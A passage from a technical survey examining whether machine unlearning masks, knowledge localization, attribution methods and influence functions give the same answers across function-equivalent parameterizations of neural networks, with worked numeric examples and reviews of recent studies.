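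The third rule uses weight times gradient. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, compute |w·g| separately on the forget set and the retain set, because a weight that matters to a forgotten picture of a cat may also matter to similar pictures that the model should still recognize. They combine the two scores using their difference, a weighted difference or their ratio. They then average the highest scores within each neuron and select neurons until the mask holds 30% of the weights. They reset the selected weights to random values and retrain them on the retain set. In eleven settings with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, selection by the combined scores did less damage to similar retained images than selection by the forget set alone.

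### Multiplying one weight by ten

The three rules respond differently to rescaling. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a forget gradient of 2 and Fisher values of 4 on the forget set and 2 on all the data. We multiply the weight by 10 and divide its partner by 10, so the function stays the same.

| Quantity | Original | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 5 |
| Forget gradient | 2 | 0.2 |
| Fisher, forget set | 4 | 0.04 |
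| Fisher, all data | 2 | 0.02 |
| Ratio of the Fisher values | 2 | 2 |
| Weight × forget gradient | 1 | 1 |

With a SalUn threshold of 1, the weight drops out of the mask, and its partner may enter it because the partner's gradient grows tenfold. Rescaling whole layers has a larger effect. If two layers have the same number of weights and no gradient is zero, rescaling by a large enough factor makes every gradient in the second layer larger than every gradient in the first. If the network has only these two layers, the median threshold then selects every weight in the second layer and none in the first.

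Selective synaptic dampening is equivariant under rescaling. With α and λ both equal to 1, it selects the weight in both networks and halves it, from 0.5 to 0.25 in one and from 5 to 2.5 in the other. The weight's partner is ten times smaller in the second network, so the two networks still compute the same function as each other.

The similarity-aware method selects the same weights after rescaling, but its next step, resetting those weights, does not have the same effect. The method draws new values from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs, regardless of the size of the old weights. Consider a network rescaled by multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. If the method resets only the incoming weights, their new values have the same typical size in the original and rescaled networks, but the outgoing weights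 are still ten times smaller in the rescaled one. The neuron therefore contributes about a tenth as much there, and retraining starts from a different function.

*WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses relative changes. It considers how the loss on the forget set responds when a weight w becomes (1 + μ)w and the other weights adjust to keep the loss on the retain set low. A relative change has the same effect in both rescaled networks, so this response does not depend on scale. However, calculating it involves the inverse Hessian of the retain loss, and the common shortcut of replacing that matrix with a multiple of the identity would make the result depend on scale again.

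### Why all three masks fail under rotation

A mask that selects individual weights cannot carry over when a rotation mixes them. Suppose two weights have Fisher values of 9 and 1 on the forget set and 1 and 9 on all the data, with no off-diagonal entries. The ratios of forget-set to all-data values are 9 and 1/9, so dampening with α = 2 selects the first weight. After a 45-degree rotation, all four diagonal values are 5 and both ratios are 1, so dampening selects neither.

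Selecting weights by gradient also depends on the parameterization. The rotation changes a gradient of (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41), so a threshold of 1 selects one weight before the rotation and two after it. Weight times gradient also changes under rotation. In the earlier example, the same rotation raised a neuron's total score from 0 to 1.

This objection doesn't apply to the ResNet experiments, because relu units don't allow such rotations, but it does apply to the vision transformer that Foster and colleagues also tested, because value coordinates inside an attention head can rotate freely. We could avoid the problem by using the full Fisher matrices to find the directions with the highest ratio of forget information to total information. If the total-information matrix is invertible, those directions are equivariant under any invertible change of basis. But they are mixtures of weights,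 so the result would no longer be a mask.

### Do selected weights work better than random ones?

Even a mask that passes the invariance test may not help with unlearning. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared three selection methods, including an adapted version of WAGLE, with random selection on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The forget set was a tenth of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors. Each method chose 10% of the MLP neurons, and training changed only those neurons' outgoing weights. The main score was the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, where higher is better. Random selection scored 0.529 on Llama, against 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods, and 0.582 on OLMo, against 0.508 to 0.542.

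Perhaps the methods had just picked the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, using all its weights.
2. They chose a random 10% of the neurons and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights on the forget set.
3. They ran unlearning twice, once on the chosen neurons and once on a different random 10%.

Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, knowing the right neurons gave no clear advantage. The smallest of the 16 p-values was 0.31. With one method on Llama, changing the planted neurons gave a score of 0.619 and changing the others gave 0.625. Lee and colleagues then trained the model's MLP outputs to match those of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Changing the wrong neurons reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

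Each comparison used only five random seeds, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. Lee and colleagues also caution that knowledge acquired in ordinary training, which updates all the weights, may behave differently. But the choice of coordinates is unlikely to explain the result, because the known coordinate changes that preserve the network's function keep each neuron's outgoing weights together.

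Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested finding knowledge separately from removing it. They planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter. Their locator identified the storage site with an AUROC of 0.981, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But unlearning worked better at the storage site for only 17 of 36 targets. It worked better in the adapter for 35 of the 36, almost regardless of where the fact was stored.

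In a second experiment, with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, Qian and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing neurons' outgoing weights. Random choice did better than seven of the other nine under both unlearning objectives. Their own method, which ranks neurons by the predicted effect of the actual unlearning step, beat random choice by only 0.005 and 0.007 on their utility score. It beat WAGLE by 0.136 and 0.298.

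That ranking is also nearly invariant. Each neuron's score is the predicted forgetting minus the predicted damage, divided by the predicted effect on neutral text. Each term is a dot product of two gradients. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by c divides every term by c², and this factor cancels in the quotient, except for the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero.

### Evidence that location matters

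Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reach a more favourable conclusion about localization. They planted the personal details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups, each assigned its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group updated only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated the whole model. They used three groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

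For each unlearning method, they measured how well the changes to individual weights distinguished the forget groups' weights from all the others. SimNPO, a strong method that can change any weight, scored 0.515 (chance is 0.5) on email addresses in the smaller model, but it still removed the addresses from the model's answers. A simple method that received the correct mask scored 0.915, as expected. It caused slightly more forgetting than SimNPO and did less damage to general ability.

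This comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because the two methods also used different training objectives and there was no random mask of the same size. The setup may also favour the correct mask, because the retained people's details were planted in other weights, which training inside the forget mask left untouched. By contrast, Lee and colleagues had trained the retained facts into all the weights, including those they later used for unlearning.

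The score of 0.915 is also specific to the original coordinates. Rotating the value coordinates of an attention head would mix masked weights with unmasked ones, and the planted details would no longer correspond to individual weights. Boglioni and colleagues know which weights training changed, which is a fact about the file's history.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) examines knowledge that nobody deliberately planted in the models. It identifies hundreds of "concept vectors", which are vectors of weights associated with particular concepts, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but removing them directly removed the associated knowledge.

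Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest support for localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguish the layers that look up a fact from the later parts that turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly. For facts from CounterFact, they looked for the MLPs that contributed most to the answer through those later parts.

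They then fine-tuned the lookup layers of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give new answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned parts chosen by causal tracing, random parts, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model. The lookup layers, the traced parts and the random parts contained equal numbers of weights. They trained on sentences such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of" and tested whether the new answer carried over to multiple-choice questions. With 16 or 64 edited athletes, multiple-choice accuracy was more than 40% higher for the lookup layers than for the other choices. Selection by causal tracing often did no better than training the whole model.

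The advantage was smaller in other tasks. When Guo and colleagues changed the answer for every athlete in one sport, most choices of weights did about equally well. On CounterFact, choosing the lookup layers again gave the best multiple-choice results and slightly fewer unintended changes to similar facts.

| Study | Selected part | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Highest-scoring 10% of neurons | Random 10% | Random selection did better |
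| Lee and colleagues | Neurons with planted facts | Different random neurons | No clear difference |
| Qian and colleagues | Site of a planted fact | The other site | Storage site was better for 17 of 36 |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Weights with planted details | Methods without the mask | Better forgetting, less damage |
| Guo and colleagues | MLP layers that look up facts | Traced, random or all parts | Edits carried over better to new formats |

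The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues planted facts in neurons scattered at random through the network, with no common role in the computation, while Guo and colleagues chose whole layers because of their role. Changing a fact where the model looks it up affects everything later layers do with it, but a change near the output may alter the answer to only one form of the question. Guo and colleagues also mainly tested replacing answers, and looked for differences between question formats that a single curve of forgetting against retention could miss. A direct test would apply both studies' measures to the same facts, layers and unlearning method.

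### Removing memorized text by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, try to remove memorized text in general, without using a forget set. Earlier work had linked individual memorized examples to sharp directions in the loss. But each example has its own sharp directions, so they look flat when averaged over many examples. Directions that many examples share keep a moderate curvature in the average. Merullo and colleagues therefore remove the flattest directions.

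They work on one MLP matrix W at a time. Let x be the matrix's input and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. From about 20 million tokens, they compute

A = average of xxᵀ, and G = average of ggᵀ.

K-FAC, a standard approximation, estimates the Fisher information of W from these two matrices. If vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ and uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, the estimated curvature along uᵢvⱼᵀ is λᵢμⱼ. The method keeps the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest:

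new W = Σ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ, summed over the pairs it keeps.

In OLMo 2 7B, the directions separated the two kinds of text. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flatter half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the top tenth by curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Deleting flat directions suppressed memorized passages about as well as a method given those passages as its forget set, and it suppressed far more passages outside that set. The deletion largely spared logical reasoning and questions whose answers were in the prompt, but it damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, which shows that the model used the deleted directions for more than reciting text.

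These directions are equivariant under rotation. If U rotates the input, W becomes WUᵀ and A becomes UAUᵀ. The eigenvalues stay the same and each vⱼ becomes Uvⱼ, so the method keeps the corresponding pairs and the edited networks compute the same function. The same argument applies to rotations of the output.

Unequal rescaling breaks this, because it stretches the input and changes which directions are perpendicular. Suppose a matrix has one output and reads two neurons with weights (1, 1), and

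A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1. If the method keeps 70% of the total curvature, it deletes the direction (1, −1). The weights have no component along that direction, so nothing changes. Now multiply the second neuron's activity by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The weights become (1, 0.1), and A becomes

[[2, 10], [10, 200]],

with eigenvalues of about 200.5 and 1.5. The method again deletes the lower one, but its direction is now almost entirely the first neuron. The weights become about (0.008, 0.15), which corresponds to (0.008, 1.5) in the original units. The same rule leaves one network alone and nearly disconnects a neuron in its equivalent. SwiGLU models such as OLMo 2 allow this rescaling, so "the flattest directions" in their MLPs are partly a matter of the neurons' scale.

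### Assigning knowledge to a block during training

Developers can decide before training where knowledge should go, instead of looking for it afterward. Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) does this by masking the gradient differently for different training data. A developer might reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons for virology. When the model trains on text labelled as virology, the mask blocks updates to all the other weights. Ordinary text can update the rest of the model. If the training works as intended, deleting the reserved block afterward removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

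Shilov and colleagues later introduced a method of this kind for language models, called selective gradient masking. It sets gradients to zero so that examples from the target domain update only the weights reserved for that domain. Boglioni and colleagues used the same principle to plant personal details, but the weights they reserved were individual ones scattered across the model.

A claim about a whole block survives changes of parameterization better than a claim about scattered weights. If the block consists of complete heads and neurons, the known function-preserving changes don't alter its boundary. Deleting the block therefore has the same effect on all equivalent networks, apart from the problem with biases described earlier.

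Some of the knowledge may still be stored outside the block. Masking limits which weights an example updates, but it doesn't limit which weights the model uses to process that example. Unlabelled virology in the ordinary text can teach the rest of the model the same facts, and later training can build on what the block already computes. So developers still have to delete the block and measure what the model can do without it. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that confining sensitive data during training may be better than searching for it later, since knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localized.

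### Small distances and flat minima

Some researchers also control unlearning by penalizing large weight changes. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes editing and unlearning as one objective with a penalty on the update, such as its squared length or a norm based on Fisher information. The penalty can help limit damage, but a small update is weak evidence of what the model has kept.

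In the network a · relu(b · x), moving (a, b) from (0.2, 30) to (0, 30) is a distance of only 0.2 but makes the output zero for every input. Moving from (2, 3) to (0.2, 30) is a distance of about 27 but leaves every output unchanged. For small updates, a penalty based on the full Fisher matrix doesn't depend on the parameterization. However, it measures the change in outputs only on the data used to compute the matrix, so it doesn't cover knowledge missing from those data.

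Distance from a retrained model has the same weakness. In their survey *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that similar weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for suppressing the unwanted outputs. They propose specifying which prompts, including paraphrases, should no longer produce the target and which nearby content the model should keep, then testing the outputs for both.

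Low sharpness is no better as evidence that a fact has been removed. In the sharp-minima example, the loss is (θ₁θ₂ − 1)²/2, and we can treat the output of 1 as the fact to remove. At (1, 1) the network still gives that output, and the trace of the Hessian is 2. At (3, 0) the output is zero, so the fact is gone, but the trace is higher, at 9. An invariant measure of sharpness would remove the effect of scale, but it would still describe how the loss responds to changes in the weights, and a network can give the same answer whether that response is strong or weak.

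## Attribution to inputs, training examples and activations

Editing and unlearning change a model's weights. Attribution methods instead trace an output back to input pixels, training examples or patterns in the model's internal activity, without changing the weights. Inputs lie outside the network, so the credit each input gets need not depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights the model uses. Attributions to training examples and internal activity may depend on that choice, because training examples affect the model through its weights and a rotation can change the coordinates of its activity.

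### Input gradients depend only on the function

The simplest input attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input. For a · relu(b · x) with positive x, the gradient is 6 whether (a, b) is (2, 3) or (0.2, 30). Equivalent weights compute the same function, so they always give the same input gradient.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) made this property a requirement called implementation invariance. An attribution method must give the same attributions for any two networks that produce the same output on every input, even if their architectures differ. This is stricter than the invariance test, which compares weights for a single architecture.

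Input gradients meet the requirement because the chain rule gives the same total derivative however the network splits up the computation. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead use ratios of finite differences, which can avoid flat regions where the gradient is zero. But those ratios can depend on the intermediate steps. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks:

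relu(relu(x₁) − relu(x₂) − 1) and relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂)).

If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer relu are equal, and if x₁ is below 1, both outputs are zero. The networks differ only in which neuron has the bias of −1, so we can treat them as two equivalent sets of weights for one architecture.

Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline, the reference input (0, 0). In the first network, the outer relu's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLift uses a ratio of 1/2 and assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. In the second network, the ratio is 1 and the attributions are 2 and −1. LRP also gives different attributions for the two networks. Reordering or rescaling neurons does not affect the basic versions of either method, so a test limited to those changes would not have revealed these differences.

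Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the input gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

attribution to xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line.

In both example networks, the derivatives are 0 on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second half. The attributions are therefore 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the change in output. The gradient at the input can be zero even when the output changes along the line. For example, 1 − relu(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero.

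Function-preserving changes do not affect input gradients or integrated gradients, but they can change DeepLift and LRP attributions. Kim's claim that such changes do not affect input-side attributions is therefore true only for some methods.

More than one attribution method satisfies implementation invariance, and these methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a few axioms single out integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

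Attribution in language models takes an extra step, because the inputs are tokens and the model's weights turn each token into an embedding. Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 1) and the gradient with respect to it is (3, 1). Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives contributions of 3 and 1. If we rotate the residual stream by 45 degrees, the contributions become 4 and 0, but their total is still 4. We can therefore assign credit to the token but not to a coordinate of its embedding.

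### Shifting the inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant image m to every input and compensated by changing each first-layer bias from b to b − wᵀm, where w contains the neuron's incoming weights. Every neuron then has the same activity as before, and they argue that the attributions should stay the same too.

A one-pixel network that computes 2x gives an output of 1 for a pixel of 0.5. If we subtract 1 from every pixel and change the network to 2x + 2 to compensate, the same pixel, now −0.5, still gives 1. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but gradient times input is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

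Kindermans and colleagues tested this shift on a network for handwritten digits, moving the pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Raw gradients gave the same maps before and after the shift. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps. Integrated gradients also gave the same maps when the baseline was a uniform image set to the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings. With that baseline, the maps did change when the team added a checkered pattern instead of a constant, because a uniform image no longer represented the original black image.

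Integrated gradients' failure is less serious than DeepLift's. An all-zero baseline is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the method compares the digit with a different image in each. If we shift the baseline along with the data, x − x′ stays the same and integrated gradients passes for any constant image, including the checkered one. Gradient times input has no baseline, so this fix doesn't apply to it.

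### Two ways to score a training example

A different use of attribution is to identify the training examples that contributed most to an output. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example and g′ the gradient of the loss on a test example. A training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg, so it lowers the test loss by about

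η · g′ᵀg.

TracIn adds up these amounts over the steps that used the example. A cheaper version uses a few saved checkpoints instead.

Influence functions estimate how the best weights would change if we gave one example slightly more weight in training. Suppose training has reached a minimum with Hessian H, and we add the example's loss multiplied by a small number ε. The total gradient must remain zero as the minimum moves, so

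H · dθ/dε + g = 0.

Solving for dθ/dε shows that the test loss changes at a rate of −g′ᵀH⁻¹g.

To see how the two scores respond to a linear change of the weights, let θ become Jθ. The gradient g becomes (Jᵀ)⁻¹g, and H becomes (Jᵀ)⁻¹HJ⁻¹. Therefore

g′ᵀH⁻¹g becomes g′ᵀJ⁻¹ · JH⁻¹Jᵀ · (Jᵀ)⁻¹g = g′ᵀH⁻¹g,

g′ᵀg becomes g′ᵀJ⁻¹ · (Jᵀ)⁻¹g = g′ᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

The influence function is invariant to changes of parameterization. The dot product between gradients keeps its value for all gradients only if JᵀJ is the identity, where J is the Jacobian of the change, so rotations preserve it but rescaling does not.

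TracIn still correctly describes what training did with the weights it had, because gradient descent depends on the coordinates in the same way TracIn does. In the network with output θ₁θ₂, a training step that raises the output has about fifty times as much effect at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). But if someone rescales the checkpoints afterwards, the dot products no longer describe the original run. Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula should change for other training algorithms, such as Adam.

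Rescaling can affect a ranking of training examples less than a ranking of a network's parts. Pruthi and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and ranked all the images by how much each one influenced its own loss, using only the last layer. The top fifth of this ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top fifth ranked by influence functions contained less than half. Rescaling the whole last layer by one factor would multiply every image's score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged. When the scores use several layers, rescaling changes how much each layer contributes to them, so the ranking can change.

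*MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses a method that computes influence exactly by differentiating through a training run with fixed initial weights and data order. The method requires the training process to be smooth, so its validity depends on the training recipe. Like TracIn, the method describes one run, not every set of weights that computes the same function.

### When the Hessian has no inverse

The influence formula requires H⁻¹. But at a minimum of the loss, H maps to zero every direction that leaves the function unchanged, such as the direction along the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, so it has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives non-invertible Hessians as one reason why influence functions fail for modern networks, and replaces the inverse with sampling from a distribution over weights.

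The influence is still well defined if the only directions H sends to zero are those that leave the function unchanged. Let t be such a direction. No example's loss changes along t, so every example's gradient is perpendicular to it. H has no inverse, so we replace H⁻¹g with any u that satisfies Hu = g. A solution exists, and any two solutions differ only along directions like t. Since g′ᵀt = 0, every solution gives the same influence. The influence becomes ambiguous when some directions change the test output but not the training loss, because the training data don't determine how far the weights should move along them.

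The two-weight loss (θ₁θ₂ − 1)²/2 shows how the common approximations behave. Suppose we add an example with the same input but a target of 2, and multiply its loss by ε. The best output becomes (1 + 2ε)/(1 + ε), which rises at a rate of 1 at ε = 0. The table shows the estimates of this rate, with each weight treated as a separate layer. The dot product instead measures the effect of a training step per unit of learning rate.

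| Method | At (1, 1): layer 1 + layer 2 | At (10, 0.1): layer 1 + layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.01 + 100 = 100.01 |
| Full Hessian, shortest solution | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.0001 + 0.9999 = 1 |
| Full Hessian, damping of 1 | 0.333 + 0.333 = 0.667 | 0.0001 + 0.990 = 0.990 |
| Each layer separately, no damping | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Each layer separately, damping of 0.1 × its curvature | 0.909 + 0.909 = 1.818 | 0.909 + 0.909 = 1.818 |

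Adding a damping constant λ to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible but, as with flatness, the result depends on the coordinates. A value of λ chosen for one set of weights may work poorly for a rescaled copy. Damping is still common. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses (G + λI)⁻¹, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) tries regularization constants from 0.005 to 50 for all but one method in its experiments.

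Keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian is equivalent to the fourth row of the table, since each layer has just one weight. Rescaling does not change this estimate, but a rotation can, and here the estimate is twice the correct value.

K-FAC, the approximation that Merullo and colleagues used to remove memorized text, keeps more of the structure. As before, one matrix, A, comes from a layer's inputs, and a second, here called S, comes from the gradients at its outputs. If R and R′ are the weight gradients for the two examples, the layer contributes

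trace(R′ᵀ S⁻¹ R A⁻¹)

to the estimate, apart from its sign. If an invertible matrix B changes the basis of the inputs, both weight gradients are multiplied on the right by Bᵀ and A becomes BABᵀ. The factors of B cancel in the trace. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) proves that K-FAC is invariant under a broad class of network transformations if damping is absent or negligible. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) describes this class as affine changes to a layer's activations as a group, before or after the nonlinear function. As *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018) explains, damping breaks the invariance, though it still holds approximately if the effect of damping is small.

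### Influence by layer

K-FAC treats the layers as independent, so its estimate is a sum with one term per layer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used this to divide influence among the layers of language models with up to 52 billion weights. They used EK-FAC, a refinement that keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but estimates the curvature along each pair of them directly. The influence of a training text on an answer is approximately

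Σ qₗᵀ(Gₗ + λₗI)⁻¹rₗ, summed over layers l,

where rₗ is layer l's part of the gradient of the loss on the training text, and qₗ is its part of the gradient for the answer, with the sign reversed.

For the largest model, Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread almost evenly from the bottom layers to the top when averaged over 50 queries and the 500 most influential texts for each. For individual queries, it was concentrated in the upper layers for memorized quotations and simple factual completions, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. When they used only the middle layers, the most influential texts tended to share a theme with the query instead of its exact words.

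Dividing by the curvature makes the estimate less sensitive to coordinates than a plain dot product. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of its average curvature, so rescaling a whole layer scales the damping and the curvature by the same factor and leaves the estimate unchanged, as in the last row of the table. Rotating the residual stream also leaves it unchanged. Rescaling individual neurons by different factors, in models that allow it, can still change the estimate, because every direction in a layer gets the same damping and EK-FAC works along perpendicular eigenvectors.

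A layer's share is the estimated influence if only that layer could change. In the two-weight example, each layer could make the whole correction alone, so each has a share of 1 and the shares add up to 2, although the true total is 1. The full Hessian gives the right total but no unique way to divide it between the layers, because the model can reach the new minimum by changing the first weight, the second or both, and the resulting function is the same.

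Influence by layer therefore estimates where further training on a text could change an answer, which may not be where the model stores the relevant knowledge. This could help explain why the influence for simple facts was in the upper layers, while causal tracing identified MLPs in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two methods were also applied to different models, and Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for MLP weights, so any influence through attention weights is missing.

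They checked the estimates against the solution to a related problem that penalizes moving the weights, not by retraining the models without the texts. EK-FAC matched that solution better than gradient dot products did. But the penalty depends on the same coordinates as the damping, so the agreement doesn't show that the estimates are independent of the parameterization.

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* learns how much each group of weights should count, since some parts of a network are more valuable than others. If the method uses raw gradient products, rescaling a group changes that group's score, so the learned weighting would have to change too.

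### Counting components in activations

Researchers often summarize a model's activity by counting how many directions carry more than noise. Karasan studied parallel analysis, a common way of doing this. The method shuffles each coordinate's values separately across tokens, which preserves every coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between coordinates on average. It then compares the eigenvalues of the original activity's covariance matrix with those of the shuffled copy, counting the leading eigenvalues until one fails to exceed its shuffled counterpart by enough.

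Take again two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, measured over many tokens. Shuffling leaves the eigenvalues about the same, so the method finds no components. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance matrix is

[[5, 4], [4, 5]].

Its eigenvalues are still 9 and 1, but shuffling removes the correlation and leaves both variances at 5. The first eigenvalue now clearly exceeds the reference, so the method finds one component in the same activity.

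Karasan tested this in a system that judges whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The system uses parallel analysis to choose the main directions of the text's activations, measures how much of the answer's activations lies along them, and compares the result with a threshold. Karasan used five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights and three sets of questions, on finance, scientific papers and general knowledge. Applying five function-preserving rotations to each model gave 75 comparisons, each with 100 texts. Karasan set the thresholds on separate questions in the original coordinates and kept them fixed after the rotation.

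In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of the texts and the final judgement changed for 26%. The median change in the number of components was 2, from an original median of 39. Random shuffling does not explain the changed judgements, because none of 1,200 judgements changed when Karasan repeated the analysis with a new random seed and no rotation.

The reference distribution explains only part of this, because the full system first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the two-coordinate example, this step gives eigenvalues of 1 and 1 before the rotation and 1.8 and 0.2 after it, so the rotation changes the observed eigenvalues and possibly the reference. To isolate the reference, Karasan removed the standardization and only subtracted each coordinate's mean. Rotation then left the observed eigenvalues unchanged but still changed the count for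 1,141 of 1,200 texts. For the full system, the study does not separate the effect of standardization from that of the reference.

More shuffling would not solve the problem. Karasan proves that no reference built only from the observed activity can simultaneously preserve every coordinate's distribution, rotate with the activity and remove the correlations. A reference that did the first two would preserve the distribution along every direction, since a rotation can turn any direction into a coordinate. Those distributions together determine the correlations, so it would preserve the correlations too.

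Two alternative scores avoid the problem by using only dot products between tokens' activity vectors, which rotations preserve. One keeps enough directions to explain 90% of the variance, and the other gives weaker directions less weight. Neither score changed by more than about 0.00000005 under any rotation. They distinguished texts with and without the evidence about as well as parallel analysis did, with median AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for parallel analysis. The model's probability for the correct answer, which requires no analysis of internal activity, scored 0.689.

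## How training selects one set of weights among equivalents

The objections in the previous sections treat all equivalent sets of weights as interchangeable. A defender of localization can reply that training does not choose among them at random. A training run starts from a particular kind of random initialization, follows a particular algorithm and usually includes weight decay. If these choices lead to much the same option among the equivalents every time, a measurement that depends on coordinates could still be informative. This reply works fairly well for the scale of paired weights but much less well for rotations.

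### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For the two-weight loss (θ₁θ₂ − 1)²/2, let e = θ₁θ₂ − 1. The weights then move at the rates

dθ₁/dt = −eθ₂ and dθ₂/dt = −eθ₁.

Both θ₁² and θ₂² thus change at the rate −2eθ₁θ₂, so θ₁² − θ₂² stays constant throughout training. Only one point with positive weights on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 has the same difference as the starting point. Training from (2, 0.1) therefore ends at about (2.06, 0.49).

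Training from (0.2, 0.1) ends at about (1.01, 0.99). One weight starts twice as large as the other, but their squares differ by only 0.03, which hardly matters once both weights have grown to about 1. Small initial weights thus lead to nearly balanced final ones.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that for every neuron in a relu network, gradient flow conserves the squared norm of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to other nonlinear functions and measures how far conservation fails when a function does not commute with scaling. Neurons with such functions generally can't be rescaled without changing the network's outputs, so there is no need to explain why training selects one scale among equivalents.

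An attention head's value and output matrices have no nonlinear function between them, which gives a stronger law. If Z is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product OV, then V changes at the rate −OᵀZ and O at the rate −ZVᵀ. Both VVᵀ and OᵀO therefore change at the rate

−(OᵀZVᵀ + VZᵀO),

and the whole matrix VVᵀ − OᵀO stays constant. If it starts at zero, it remains zero. For matrices of full rank, the only changes of basis that keep it at zero are rotations. Gradient flow can thus rule out all the unequal stretching that the function allows, but it leaves the rotation open.

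### Finite steps, Adam and weight decay

Practical training algorithms follow these laws only approximately. In the two-weight example, one gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ₁² − θ₂² by 1 − η²e². With η = 0.1 and e = 1, the step shrinks the difference by 1%. Kim credits Kunin and colleagues (2021) with analysing how finite steps and adaptive algorithms such as Adam break the conservation laws.

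Adam also leads to different weights. In its simplest form, it moves both weights by the same amount, so it conserves θ₁ − θ₂ in this example. Starting from (2, 0.1), it ends at about (2.33, 0.43), whereas gradient flow ended at (2.06, 0.49). *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) derives a balance law for a family of algorithms, with gradient flow as a special case. The equivalent weights a run reaches therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the starting point.

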